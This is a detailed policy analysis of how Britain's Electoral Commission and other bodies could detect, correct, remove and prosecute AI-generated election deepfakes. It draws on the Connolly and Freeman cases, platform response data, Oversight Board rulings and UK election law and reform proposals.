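A warning helps some candidates more than others. A party leader has a press office that can reply within minutes, while an independent council candidate may be at work with their phone off. Candidates can also make things worse by how they respond. Reposting a fake to denounce it shows it to their followers, and announcing that "the Electoral Commission has confirmed a smear against me" may imply that an opponent made it, although the Commission does not investigate who made a clip before responding.

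Sending warnings too early would also cause false alarms. At the pilot's rate of about 15 flags for each serious case, warning people about every flag would have produced about 14 unnecessary messages for each useful one. A good warning would include a link to the clip, a saved copy, the number of views so far, the analyst's level of confidence and a request not to repost the clip. The Commission would also need to apply the same threshold to every party, because it would look partisan if it seemed to warn one side more readily.

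### Correcting false claims about voting

A public correction works best for claims about the voting process, and it is the only one of these responses that can reach people who saw a fake in a WhatsApp group.

The main danger of a public correction is that it draws attention to a fake few people have seen. Suppose that 300 people in one ward have seen a video saying that a candidate has withdrawn, and the Commission's correction reaches 100,000 people through the national news. If 1% of them look up the video, it gains 1,000 viewers, more than three times its original audience. The Commission can reduce this risk by stating the fact without describing the fake, for example by announcing that voting will go ahead on Thursday and that everyone on the ballot paper is still standing. It can also leave the returning officer and the local paper to correct a local falsehood. Once a fake has spread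 widely, a correction has to mention it, or viewers may not realise that the video they saw was false.

A mistaken correction could do more harm than a mistaken warning because it is public. Eichler pointed out that flagging a genuine item as fake could itself create misinformation. Frequent corrections could also lead people to assume that anything the Commission hasn't corrected is true.

### Asking for removal

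A successful removal request stops people from seeing that copy of a post and doesn't draw attention to it. But other people may already have downloaded the clip and reposted it elsewhere. Removal also doesn't help people who have seen it, and it can destroy evidence unless the Commission has saved a copy in its evidence locker.

The Commission would be asking a private company to delete political speech during an election, which could draw accusations of censorship even when the speech is fake. When Eichler asked what would happen if the company refused, Rangarajan replied that "our role is not to police platforms" and talked about alerting the right organisations, preserving evidence and informing the public. So if a company refused, the Commission would rely on these other responses unless Parliament gave it takedown powers.

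### The three-hour target

Ball reported that Rangarajan based his three-hour target on how quickly a clip can go viral. The three hours start when somebody posts the clip, not when the software finds it. The target covers only the warning, so any reply, correction or removal would come later.

Rangarajan does not seem to have published data behind the figure, and clips spread at very different speeds. The reasoning is sound, though, because a delay lets more people see a clip when its audience is growing quickly. If a clip starts with 100 views and the total doubles every half-hour, it has 6,400 views after three hours and 25,600 after four, so the fourth hour adds about three times as many views as the first three combined.

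The Commission has not said how it would divide up the time. This division is purely illustrative:

| Stage | Time allowed | What could cause a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 60 minutes | The search runs at intervals, or the platform supplies new posts late |
| Scoring | 10 minutes | The software has to download a long video or run several detectors |
| Review | 75 minutes | The analyst is busy or asleep, or cannot find the original footage |
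| Contact | 35 minutes | Nobody has a current phone number for the candidate |

Scoring is the quickest stage, so a faster detector would save very little time. Searching more often could save much more. If the software searches once an hour, a post waits 30 minutes on average before collection, and searching every ten minutes would cut that to five. More frequent searches may cost more, and they would not find a clip whose caption contains none of the search terms. That clip may go undetected until someone reports it, and the three hours could be over by then.

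Review is the hardest stage to shorten safely. An analyst may need an hour to find an original broadcast, and getting a second opinion takes longer still. One solution is to contact the candidate during the review, since the analyst may need to ask them about the recording anyway. The software ran around the clock, but the Commission does not appear to have said whether its analysts also worked overnight. If nobody is on duty between midnight and 7am, the Commission can't meet the target for a clip posted at 11pm unless an analyst sees it before midnight.

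The Commission can easily prepare for contacting candidates. Because there are more than 25,000 of them, it would need to collect emergency contact numbers during nominations, or agree with each party on one person who can reach all its candidates. Independent candidates would need a separate arrangement.

### The Connolly deepfake, hour by hour

The fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the Irish presidential election is a good test of the target because reporters recorded roughly when it appeared and when it came down. According to EDMO Ireland, it appeared late on Tuesday 21 October 2025, after a televised debate and three days before the vote. The video imitated RTÉ's evening news. A synthetic version of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that Connolly had withdrawn, and a synthetic Connolly confirmed it. A fake political correspondent then said that the election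 was cancelled and that Heather Humphreys, the only other candidate still campaigning, would automatically become president.

An account called "RTÉ News AI" posted the deepfake video of Catherine Connolly on Facebook, where it stayed up for almost 12 hours and was shared nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reported almost 30,000 views there. Engadget's *Meta removes AI deepfake video of Irish presidential candidate* gives a similar number for shares, which is probably a mistake. Even if every view came from a different Irish voter, that would be less than 1% of the electorate. But the video also spread on X, and the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* put its audience in the tens of thousands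 on each platform.

*Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and another campaign group, found that copies of the video on YouTube carried an AI-generated label, while those on Facebook did not. The video had few of the usual signs of fakery and was much more convincing than most of the AI content the investigators found.

Connolly responded on Wednesday. She said that she was "absolutely still a candidate" and called on social media companies to remove fake election content swiftly (Carey, 2025, *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race*). She also complained formally to Ireland's electoral commission (Law Society of Ireland, 2025, *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’*). Meta removed the account. The Irish Times reported that it did so after a call from the Irish Independent newspaper, while the Irish Examiner credited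 concerns raised by the electoral commission, and both could be right. RTÉ reported that the videos were gone from Facebook and YouTube by Wednesday morning. Voting went ahead on Friday.

Under Rangarajan's target, the warning would have reached Connolly's campaign in the early hours of Wednesday, but it would probably not have brought the video down much sooner. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (2026), a study by O'Brien and Culloty for EDMO Ireland, found that Meta took an average of eight hours to respond to reports from one group of monitors during that election. A warning after three hours and a response eight hours later would have taken 11 hours in total, only slightly less than the 12 hours or so that the video actually stayed up. Meta might have moved faster for a case this serious, but warning a candidate does not give them the power to make a platform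 act.

The warning would have been more useful for correcting the record. The campaign could have prepared a denial before breakfast, and RTÉ could have opened its morning bulletins by disowning the fake. Many people who saw the video on waking would then have heard the correction at about the same time. Nobody has published hourly view counts, so we can't tell how many people this would have helped. If the views had come at an even rate, about 7,500 would have come before the warning and 22,500 after it. The number after the warning may have been higher still, because most of the country was asleep overnight.

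The Irish authorities also had a much earlier chance to act. ISD found that the account had posted at least two other videos since September with disinformation about Connolly or the election. A monitor who noticed that the account was using the national broadcaster's name could have reported it for impersonation weeks before the final video appeared.

### How platforms respond to outside requests

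O'Brien and Culloty's study gives the best evidence on what happens when an outside body reports election content. For about five weeks around the vote, EDMO Ireland took part in a Rapid Response System, which lets monitors report urgent material to companies that have signed an EU code on disinformation. The companies agreed to review reports quickly and explain their decisions, but they did not have to remove anything. X did not take part because it had left the code in 2023.

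The researchers followed relevant accounts, keywords and hashtags on several platforms and took tips from fact-checkers and civil society groups. They then checked each item against the platform's own terms before reporting it. An analyst trained in digital forensics examined suspected AI content, using two detection services as an additional check. The researchers reported 177 items in all. The main categories were:

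| Type of item | Facebook and Instagram acted on | TikTok acted on | YouTube acted on | LinkedIn acted on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | 1 of 37 | 12 of 30 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 5 | 13 of 85 |
| AI-generated election content | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 13 of 26 |
| Harassment and abuse | 2 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | none reported | 9 of 13 |
| Illegal content | 41 of 41 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 1 | none reported | 49 of 49 |

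Platforms acted on about half of all reports, but that figure is misleading because it includes illegal items, which they acted on much more often. Most of the illegal items were photographs of ballot papers, which Irish law bans people from sharing before the polls close. Platforms acted on 38 of the other 128 items (30%), and Meta's two platforms acted on only five of 50.

"Acted on" can also mean a milder step than removal. Seven of YouTube's eight actions on AI content were labels, which disappear when somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. TikTok removed five of the ten AI items reported to it. Platforms also rarely labelled such material unprompted. A separate ISD investigation found labels on only 14% of 43 election posts with AI-generated media.

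The researchers chose the items and decided for themselves what broke the rules, so the low figure for disinformation may partly mean that they read the rules more broadly than the companies did. That doesn't explain the platforms' inconsistent decisions, however. EDMO Ireland reported five TikTok posts claiming that the government had banned candidates from running, and TikTok removed one but left up the other four, which made much the same claim. Meta left up six posts based on an invented quotation from a High Court judge, even though the researchers had sent it a fact-check by its own Irish fact-checking partner. Company representatives often could not explain decisions like these.

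Platforms may handle the most urgent cases better than the figures show. People who found especially serious content could report it directly instead of waiting for EDMO Ireland, and Meta's removal of the Connolly video does not seem to be among the actions in the table. Platforms may also give more attention to a national regulator than to a group of researchers. Even so, the average response took about six hours at TikTok, eight at Meta and 20 at LinkedIn, and many items stayed up for days. An election authority should therefore not count on platforms to remove a clip while it is still going viral.

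### The platforms' rules

The results partly reflect what the rules allow. O'Brien and Culloty set out the main ones:

| Platform | False claims about elections | Realistic AI-made content |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Bans voter suppression, false claims about candidates' eligibility and incitement to interfere with the process | Uploaders must disclose it; YouTube may add a label, and may remove content or cut off earnings for repeated failures |
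| Facebook and Instagram | Meta removes misinformation likely to interfere directly with people's ability to take part | Meta may add a label if there is a "particularly high risk" of deceiving the public on an important matter |
| TikTok | Bans false claims about how to vote, who can vote or the result | Uploaders must label it; TikTok bans AI content that misleads on matters of public importance or harms individuals |
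| LinkedIn | Bans false content and attempts to interfere with an election | Bans showing a person saying or doing something they did not, unless the poster clearly discloses that it is fake |

X also prohibits activity likely to interfere with people's ability to vote, according to ISD.

The Commission has a stronger case under these rules when a fake concerns the voting process. A false polling date breaks most of them, and a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn can be reported as a false claim about who is standing. The rules are much less consistent about a cloned voice making offensive remarks. TikTok and LinkedIn appear to ban an undisclosed clip of this kind, while YouTube may only label it and Meta may do nothing. The Commission therefore has to write a different request for each platform, citing the rule that the post breaks there, because telling Meta, for example, that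 a clip is fake is not enough to get it removed.

### The Scottish councillor's video

A case from Scotland shows how narrowly Meta applied its rules. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they raped women. The video was in an album with a real photograph of her at a protest against the far right. The album and video had more than 5,000 views, according to the decision summary in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). Meta set up the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

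The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying and harassment. Meta's systems did not prioritise the reports, so no employee looked at them. Both people appealed, with the same result. The other user then took the case to the Board. Meta's specialists examined the video only after the Board raised the case, and they decided to leave it up without a label.

The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), which announced the case in May, gives Meta's reasons. Meta's rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" protects private individuals but not adult public figures. The company did not consider the video hate speech because it took the words to be about some refugees, not all or most. It did not treat the video as harmful misinformation because none of its Trusted Partners (outside organisations that alert it to risks) had flagged the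 video, and Meta saw no interference with an election. Meta argued against a label on the grounds that the video was satirical, had attracted little engagement and had not appeared during an election or crisis. Meta's own account, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), adds that the video seemed intended to be funny.

On 17 September 2026 the Board overruled Meta and ordered it to remove the video. The majority found that the words accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, which broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct. A minority disagreed because they thought that the words targeted the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved more protection.

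The order is of limited help to other politicians because the majority said that, without the hate speech, the video's falsity would have justified a "High Risk AI" label but not removal. One minority preferred a milder label, while another would have removed the video as misinformation because the harm was serious and Meta applies few labels in practice. Under the majority's reasoning, a fake that showed the councillor insulting pensioners or promising to close a school would probably have stayed online with a label.

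Some of Meta's reasons for leaving a fake unlabelled would have been weaker during the pilot. A fake of a candidate posted in late April 2026 would have appeared during an election, so Meta could not have cited the timing. It could still have called the clip satire or pointed to a small audience, although a few thousand views can be enough to reach most voters in a council ward. An election does not guarantee removal either. Meta also left up an apparently AI-generated video of the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar, according to its *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, noted that the video appeared during the 2026 election campaign and urged the Board to support labels wherever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public.

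The Board called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across this case and another it decided the same day (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). They include showing high-risk content to fewer people and putting a warning screen in front of AI-generated material (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate*, 2026). Meta had 60 days to respond but does not have to adopt the recommendations.

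According to Bot Mutiny, the councillor had reported the video to both Meta and the police to try to get it removed. The order came about ten months after the video appeared. She was not up for election in 2026, but a candidate who was would have needed a human reviewer at Meta within hours. An election authority should therefore arrange a direct contact at each platform before the campaign starts, and ask Meta whether the authority can become a Trusted Partner.

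## Referring cases to the police and the law that applies

Making a deepfake of a politician is not in itself a crime in Britain unless the fake is sexual, so an analyst who wants to refer a clip to the police has to find a more general offence that fits it. The Commission can fine parties and campaigners for breaking the rules on political finance, but it cannot prosecute someone for lying about a candidate. The police investigate such cases, and prosecutors decide whether to take them to court.

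### False statements about candidates

The closest offence, in section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, is making or publishing a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, before or during an election, in order to affect that candidate's result. Anyone who believed the statement on reasonable grounds has a defence, which should protect most people who share a convincing fake. The penalty is a fine, and a conviction bars the offender from elected office for three years.

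Section 106 covers only false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, which excludes many false claims about politics. In 2010 an election court removed the Labour MP Phil Woolas for falsely claiming that an opponent had courted extremists who advocated violence. The High Court agreed that this claim attacked the opponent's personal character, but held that another false claim, that the opponent had broken a promise to live in the constituency, was about politics. By the same reasoning, section 106 probably covers a clone of a candidate's voice making racist remarks, but not one promising to close a hospital.

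It is also uncertain whether a fake recording counts as a "statement". According to Full Fact's briefing for MPs, *Establish stronger rules to deal with political deepfakes*, Parliament wrote the section with printed leaflets in mind, and the section does not mention cloned voices or altered video. A court could reasonably decide that someone who posts a fake as genuine is stating that the candidate said those words. But no court seems to have ruled on this, and the police may hesitate to spend months on a test case.

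Governments have differed on whether existing law covers election deepfakes. In May 2024 a minister told the Lords that existing offences "already address the use of deepfakes to malignly influence elections", according to Parallel Parliament (2024). Full Fact told MPs that the next government promised in March 2026 to clarify section 106 so that it would cover new technology.

Two less familiar parts of section 106 may be more useful to an election authority. The first makes it an offence to publish a claim that a candidate has withdrawn, knowing it is false, to help another candidate win. This fits the Commission's main example of a deepfake and requires no argument about personal character. The second lets a court, before any trial, order someone to stop repeating a false statement about a candidate. The candidate needs only initial evidence that the statement is false. Courts can hear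 urgent applications quickly, but the candidate has to pay a lawyer and know whom to take to court.

### Undue influence

Section 106 does not cover a false polling date, because that is not a statement about a candidate, but the offence of undue influence might. That offence is in section 114A of the 1983 Act, which Parliament added in 2022. Most of the section concerns violence, threats and other pressure on voters, but it also covers an act designed to deceive someone about the administration of an election, if the purpose is to change how people vote, stop them voting or otherwise interfere with their free choice. The maximum penalty is a year in prison.

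Undue influence is probably the best fit for a deepfake about the voting process, because prosecutors need to prove only deception and purpose, not that the clip is synthetic. In a British version of the Connolly video, it would also cover the claim that the election had been called off. If the maker wanted to cause confusion and did not care who won, the withdrawal offence would not apply, but undue influence might.

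### False communications and foreign interference

Section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023 makes it an offence to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message that the sender knows to be false and intends to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to someone likely to see it. The offence applies outside election periods too. The intent requirement makes it difficult to apply to political deepfakes, because someone who fakes a speech to lose a politician votes may not intend psychological harm, and misleading a voter is not in itself such harm. Mortimer found no apparent prosecutions for "malicious communications" over political deepfakes, and attributed this to the high legal threshold and to legal uncertainty.

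The offence of foreign interference, under section 13 of the National Security Act 2023, fits political deception much better. It covers misrepresentation intended to affect whether or how people take part in politics, and the maximum sentence is 14 years. But prosecutors must also show a link to a foreign power, for example that the person acted on its behalf and knew or should have known this. Full Fact pointed out that a foreign power may hide its involvement, and that the offence doesn't cover domestic deepfakes. The Commission disregards who made a clip when it decides how to respond, so its analysts may have little evidence of a foreign link, and the police and security agencies would have to find it.

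### Defamation

A politician can also sue for defamation. In England and Wales the claimant must show that the clip caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation, and normally has a year to start the case. A fake of a candidate using racist language could easily meet that test. However, suing is expensive and, as Mortimer noted, the account responsible is often anonymous. A judgment or settlement would usually come long after the election.

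This table shows how the law might apply to five kinds of fake. Its entries are inferences from the wording of the offences, because the courts have not ruled on how those offences apply to clips like these.

| Fake clip | Most suitable offence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An official gives the wrong polling date | Undue influence | Proving that the person meant to deceive voters |
| A candidate withdraws | Section 106, on false withdrawal | Proving that the person wanted another candidate to win |
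| A candidate makes racist remarks | Section 106, on personal character | Persuading a court that a fake recording is a statement of fact |
| A candidate announces an unpopular policy | Probably none | The falsehood is political, not personal |
| An MP changes party when no election is near | Probably none | The MP is not yet a candidate |

### What happens after a referral

Each police force has an officer who is the contact point for election crime. A useful referral would include the clip's record from the evidence locker and the analyst's reasons for thinking the clip is false. The police can then ask the platform for the account holder's details, which may take a long time if the company or the user is abroad.

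Prosecutors normally have one year to begin a case under the 1983 Act. That is long enough for many investigations, but a case could begin after the election, so a referral cannot replace a warning or a correction during the campaign. A conviction would not change the result of the election. To overturn a result, someone has to bring a separate petition, usually within 21 days. An anonymous stranger's deepfake would rarely be enough, because the petitioner would generally have to connect the offence to the winning candidate or their agents, or show that illegal practices were so widespread that they may have affected the result.

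### Differences in Scotland and Wales

Section 106 applies directly to UK general elections and to the English council elections in the pilot. Elections to the Scottish Parliament and the Senedd have their own rules, with equivalent offences. Full Fact listed undue influence in those elections separately among the election offences it wanted platforms to take more seriously. If Parliament amended section 106 to mention deepfakes, the equivalent rules for the Scottish and Welsh elections in the pilot would not change automatically.

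The false communications offence does not apply in Scotland. Prosecutors there can still use an older offence in the Communications Act 2003, which covers knowingly false messages sent to cause "annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety". This test is much easier to meet, so the same clip could be a crime in Glasgow but not in Cardiff. But Scots criminal law generally requires corroboration, which makes it harder to prove who posted something. Scotland also has its own defamation law, with a similar test of serious harm. The foreign interference offence applies throughout the UK.

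### The George Freeman video

In October 2025 a video appeared online that seemed to show George Freeman, the Conservative MP for Mid Norfolk and a former science minister, announcing that he was joining Reform UK. According to Luck's *Democracy in the age of deepfakes*, someone had cloned his voice and replaced his words. Freeman wrote in *I was the victim of an AI deepfake* that thousands of his constituents and tens of thousands of people elsewhere saw the video. He put out a denial at once, but some people asked whether the denial was fake too. Meta told him that the video did not break its rules.

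Freeman also reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime. The force does not seem to have published its reasoning, but the offences fail in fairly clear ways:

- Section 106 protects candidates. Someone can become a candidate for a general election only once Parliament has been dissolved, and no general election was due until 2029. Even during a campaign, a court might have treated a change of party as political rather than personal.
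- Undue influence did not apply because the video said nothing about how an election was being run.
- The false communications offence would have required proof that the maker intended to cause psychological or physical harm. Freeman did receive online abuse, but that does not show what the maker intended.
- Foreign interference would have required a link to a foreign power. Freeman himself did not know whether the culprit was a local prankster or part of an organised campaign.

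Freeman considered the video identity theft. The police told him that they and the Crown Prosecution Service would like to prosecute identity theft but there was a gap in the law. Using someone's identity is not a separate offence in Britain, and fraud requires an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else to lose it. When Luck asked the technology department about such videos, a spokesperson replied that platforms had to deal with fraud. That duty would help against a fake video of Freeman selling investments, but not against one of him announcing a change of party.

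He could have tried to sue for defamation, but he would first have had to identify the maker. He would also have had to show that being accused of joining a rival party, which MPs sometimes do, seriously harmed his reputation. The usual one-year deadline for suing passed in October 2026.

### Why neither Ofcom nor the Commission clearly covers election deepfakes

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content. It supervises platforms' systems and does not rule on individual posts. According to Ofcom's *Deepfake defences*, the Act requires platforms to address only some types of deepfake. A false but lawful video of a politician generally falls outside these duties.

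Even when a clip is illegal, a platform's duties depend on which offence it involves. The Act lists priority offences, and companies must assess the risk that people will use their services to commit them and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. The list includes foreign interference but not false statements about candidates or undue influence.

In September 2025 the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed out that the Act does cover those two offences. Full Fact replied that this has little practical effect, because they are not priority offences and do not appear in Ofcom's guidance on judging whether content is illegal. Platforms also only have to take the preventive measures in Ofcom's codes, so a company could comply without specifically looking for fake recordings of candidates.

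The emphasis on foreign interference leaves a large gap. Meta told a Commons committee in March 2026 that only half of the coordinated fake networks it removes are foreign influence operations, which start in one country and target another.

The Commission's powers over online campaigning mainly concern who is behind material and who pays for it. Digital campaign material often needs an imprint, a short notice naming the person responsible. A party could post a deepfake of an opponent with a correct imprint and satisfy that rule.

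Emily Darlington complained about this "weird grey area". In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Racing To Tackle AI Deepfakes Ahead Of The Next Elections*, she said Ofcom had not prioritised election deepfakes because it was working through the priorities Parliament had set. PoliticsHome also reported that responsibility within government is spread across five departments dealing with areas related to elections, misinformation and AI, and that there was concern about which would lead on the elections bill.

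Much of the material that worries MPs would remain lawful even if the regulators agreed on who was responsible. Recent AI-generated videos have falsely announced a 32-hour working week and extra tax checks for people who often travel abroad. A false policy announcement made outside a campaign is not an election offence, and neither the Commission nor Ofcom has a clear duty to deal with it. PoliticsHome cited research by the non-profit Reset Tech that found more than 150 YouTube channels promoting anti-Labour narratives, some of them using fabricated accusations. The channels had almost 1.2 billion views in 2025.

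### The reforms that MPs and campaigners want

The Commission was asking for takedown powers in January 2026, but by April it had not found the right legal wording on deepfakes. A workable power would have to specify which falsehoods it covered, how sure the Commission had to be, how quickly a platform had to act and how the person who posted the clip could appeal. The power would be easiest to justify for false claims about voting, because the Commission knows the facts. Ordering a platform to delete an alleged secret recording of a candidate would be much riskier, because the recording might be genuine and voters might need to hear it.

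Full Fact has focused on the Commission's investigative powers. The Commission has complained that it has little power to gather information outside a formal investigation, which slows it down. A wider power might let it demand view counts or account records from a platform while a clip was still spreading, without having to ask for anything to be deleted.

Since April 2025, the Commission has also wanted section 106 to cover digitally manipulated statements expressly. A month later, the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining politicians' safety, recommended making the offence easier to enforce and considering whether to extend it beyond personal character and conduct, according to Full Fact. In March, the Liberal Democrat MP Zöe Franklin called for section 106 to "explicitly criminalise the use of AI and deepfakes". A parliamentary committee on national security had gone further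 in 2024, asking the next government to consider making it illegal to create a harmful political deepfake.

Luck reported that Full Fact wanted the bill to make deepfake videos of politicians a criminal offence. In its own briefing, however, the charity asks the government for guidance on whether existing offences cover AI-generated material. It asks for amendments only if they do not, with protection for satire and legitimate political expression.

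Full Fact wants campaigners to label any material that manipulates a political figure's voice or image. The label would say that the content had been altered and name the promoter and the person and party behind it. Campaigners who broke the rule would face civil penalties such as fines. The Commission has suggested that platforms should require labels on AI-modified content during election periods. Darlington also wants labelling rules, and James Cleverly said the Conservatives would support "sensible, proportionate measures".

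Labelling would mostly affect people who already campaign openly. In November 2025 Robert Jenrick, then the Conservatives' justice spokesman, shared an AI-generated video of the justice secretary, David Lammy, dressed as a clown in the Commons. A label would have been easy to add, but the video was obviously AI-generated. Someone who fakes a candidate's withdrawal from an anonymous account would leave the label off. The rule could still help the police or a platform act against a campaigner caught omitting the label, because they would not need to prove the clip was harmful.

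Freeman instead wants Britain to follow Denmark, which has been working on a law to give people rights over their own body, facial features and voice. He also warned that Parliament too often passes laws that nobody can enforce and that technology companies can ignore.

His case is a useful test of these proposals because campaigners so often cite it:

| Proposal | Main supporters | Would it have helped with the Freeman video? |
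|---|---|---|
| Takedown powers for the Commission | Electoral Commission | Only if the powers applied between elections |
| Mention digital fakes in section 106 | Electoral Commission, Full Fact, Zöe Franklin | No, because he was not a candidate |
| Extend section 106 beyond personal conduct | Speaker's Conference, as an option to consider | No, for the same reason |
| Require campaigners to label altered material | Full Fact, Emily Darlington; Conservatives open to it | Only if a campaigner covered by the rule had posted it |
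| Require platforms to label AI content in election periods | Electoral Commission | No, because there was no election period |
| Give people rights over their likeness | George Freeman | Probably, if platforms had to honour a removal demand |

Most of these changes would help more with a fake of a candidate in late April than with the Freeman video, which prompted much of the debate. To cover that video, Parliament would have to regulate false depictions of politicians all year round, which would affect far more ordinary political speech and satire.

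### The Representation of the People Bill

The government introduced the bill on 12 February 2026, and MPs first debated it on 2 March. Its main provisions include votes at 16, changes to voter registration and stricter rules on donations. A July 2025 policy paper had proposed a code of conduct to discourage campaigns from intentionally misleading the public, but Full Fact says the government left the code out of the bill. During the March debate the minister, Samantha Dixon, acknowledged that misinformation "needs to be addressed more forcefully".

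A Commons committee examined the bill until 16 April. The government reintroduced it on 14 May in the new parliamentary session, and the bill completed its Commons stages on 2 September, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Much of the debate was about money. For example, Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) includes a long new clause to stop parties accepting cryptocurrency donations.

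The Lords held their first full debate on 14 September and began examining the bill in detail in late October. By then, Baroness Morgan, Lord Carlile, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Royall had proposed making the main electoral offences priority offences under the Online Safety Act, according to Elect Her's *Twenty amendments carrying our proposals are now on the order paper*. They also wanted a code of practice on elections under the same Act. These changes would require platforms to look for some offences they can now largely ignore, but only where the offence itself covered the clip.

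*Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported that the government had tabled almost 300 amendments of its own by 26 November. Rangarajan told a Commons committee that week that the bill would "close off very long held weaknesses", though he wanted stronger rules on political finance. He also said that the Commission would have little time to train parties, candidates and volunteers in the new rules. The government promised in March to clarify section 106, but it is unclear whether any of its amendments does so.

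In early December the bill was still in the Lords. Peers rarely force votes at committee stage and often bring their proposals back at the next stage, so a refusal from ministers at this point is not final. The Commons would also have to agree to anything the Lords added.

### The ministers' case against a ban

On Monday 30 November several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video or audio of politicians and candidates. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Connolly and Freeman videos. Mortimer reported that the government rejected the idea, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what was real online.

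If ministers meant that software cannot settle the question alone, the evidence supports them, because commercial detectors still miss fakes and wrongly flag genuine recordings. These errors are a good reason not to make platforms delete whatever a detector flags, and they also count against Freeman's suggestion of using AI to identify deepfakes automatically.

Prosecutors, however, could prove that a recording was fake without relying on a detector. They could use the original footage, evidence from the person shown, files on the suspect's computer or the suspect's messages about making the clip. If they could not prove it beyond reasonable doubt, the court would acquit. Some guilty people would escape conviction, as they do with fraud and forgery, which are still crimes even though some cases are hard to prove.

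Both of Hazarika's examples make the ministers' position harder to defend. Connolly and Freeman said at once that the videos were false, and anyone could check that Connolly was still on the ballot and that Freeman was still a Conservative. Nobody seriously doubted that Freeman's video was fake, but it remained unclear who had made it and whether the law covered it.

Parliament has also legislated against sexual deepfakes, even though they can be just as realistic as political ones. Full Fact noted that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create them. But one difference helps the ministers' case. Sharing an intimate image without consent can be illegal whether the image is real or fake, so a court may not need to decide which it is. A case about a political recording could depend entirely on authenticity, because a genuine clip of a candidate's remarks is lawful and may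 be important news, while a fake would be a crime.

That would make a broad ban open to abuse. A candidate could report a genuine but damaging recording to the police as a deepfake, and news organisations might hesitate to use it during the investigation. The ban could also cover captioned jokes and a candidate's own translated speeches unless Parliament wrote clear exceptions. These objections are stronger than the claim that nobody can tell what is real, and they apply even if detectors become very accurate.

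The government's part in the pilot also fits poorly with that claim. The Home Office's innovation unit helped the Commission buy and run the system, and the system's analysts referred misleading items to platforms or the police. Referring a clip as a deepfake makes sense only if people can sometimes establish that it is one. The pilot is consistent with a narrower version of the ministers' argument, since the Commission never let the software decide by itself.

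Parliament could avoid part of the problem by defining an offence by the deception rather than the technology. It could, for instance, make it illegal to publish a recording during an election in order to affect the result, knowing that the recording falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the recording was false, but not that AI had made it. The offence would cover a skilled impression or a deceptive edit as well as a cloned voice, and someone who shared a fake in good faith would not be guilty. It would do little about anonymous accounts abroad, and a clip can spread in a few hours, far faster than the police would be able to act.

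## Who should do the monitoring

According to Ball, Rangarajan said in October, at the panel where he gave the pilot's results, that it was "not obvious" that the Commission was the place for "major social media monitoring". He said others could do it better, if the Commission could use what they built. He wanted "a much more sovereign capability". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant a permanent national system under British control.

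He was answering a question about attacks on organisations that protect elections, and security was clearly one of his concerns. He said the Commission faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyber-attacks a month. Hackers got into its systems in August 2021 and had access to copies of the electoral registers for more than a year. A large monitoring operation would give attackers more targets, including the evidence locker and any files prepared for the police.

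### The possible monitors

The Commission and the government shared the monitoring in the pilot. Any of five kinds of organisation could lead it in future, and the table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Body | Independence from ministers | Access to data | Skill | Cost to the public | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Commission | Strong | Public posts and data it can buy | Knows elections, buys in detection | New staff and contracts | Depends on a reputation for neutrality |
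| Government unit | None | Public posts and intelligence | Strong on detectors and foreign networks | Could share existing staff and tools | Likely to be the weakest |
| Ofcom | Partial | Can demand information from platforms for its own duties | Knows platforms' systems | Existing team, but a new duty | Risks looking like a regulator of opinion |
| Fact-checkers | Strong, but reliant on donors | Mostly public posts | Strong on checking claims | Low | Varies, as politicians dispute verdicts |
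| Platforms | Strong, but commercially interested | Everything on their own service | Strong technically, weak on local politics | Low | Weakened by inconsistent decisions |

A government unit would have the best intelligence, and the Commission already relies on the security agencies to spot networks of automated accounts. But ministers belong to a party contesting the election. If a Home Office team asked a platform to delete a clip that embarrassed the governing party, many people would suspect a political motive even if the clip was fake.

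The Commission is further from ministers, but they can still influence it. The Elections Act 2022 lets the government issue a strategy and policy statement guiding its work. Rangarajan told the Foreign Affairs Committee in January that a future government could use such a statement to ask the Commission to act in a biased way (*Disinformation Diplomacy*, hearing transcript, 2026). The Representation of the People Bill would repeal that power. The Commission's chair, John Pullinger, welcomed the proposed repeal in evidence to the Speaker's Committee on the Electoral Commission in March.

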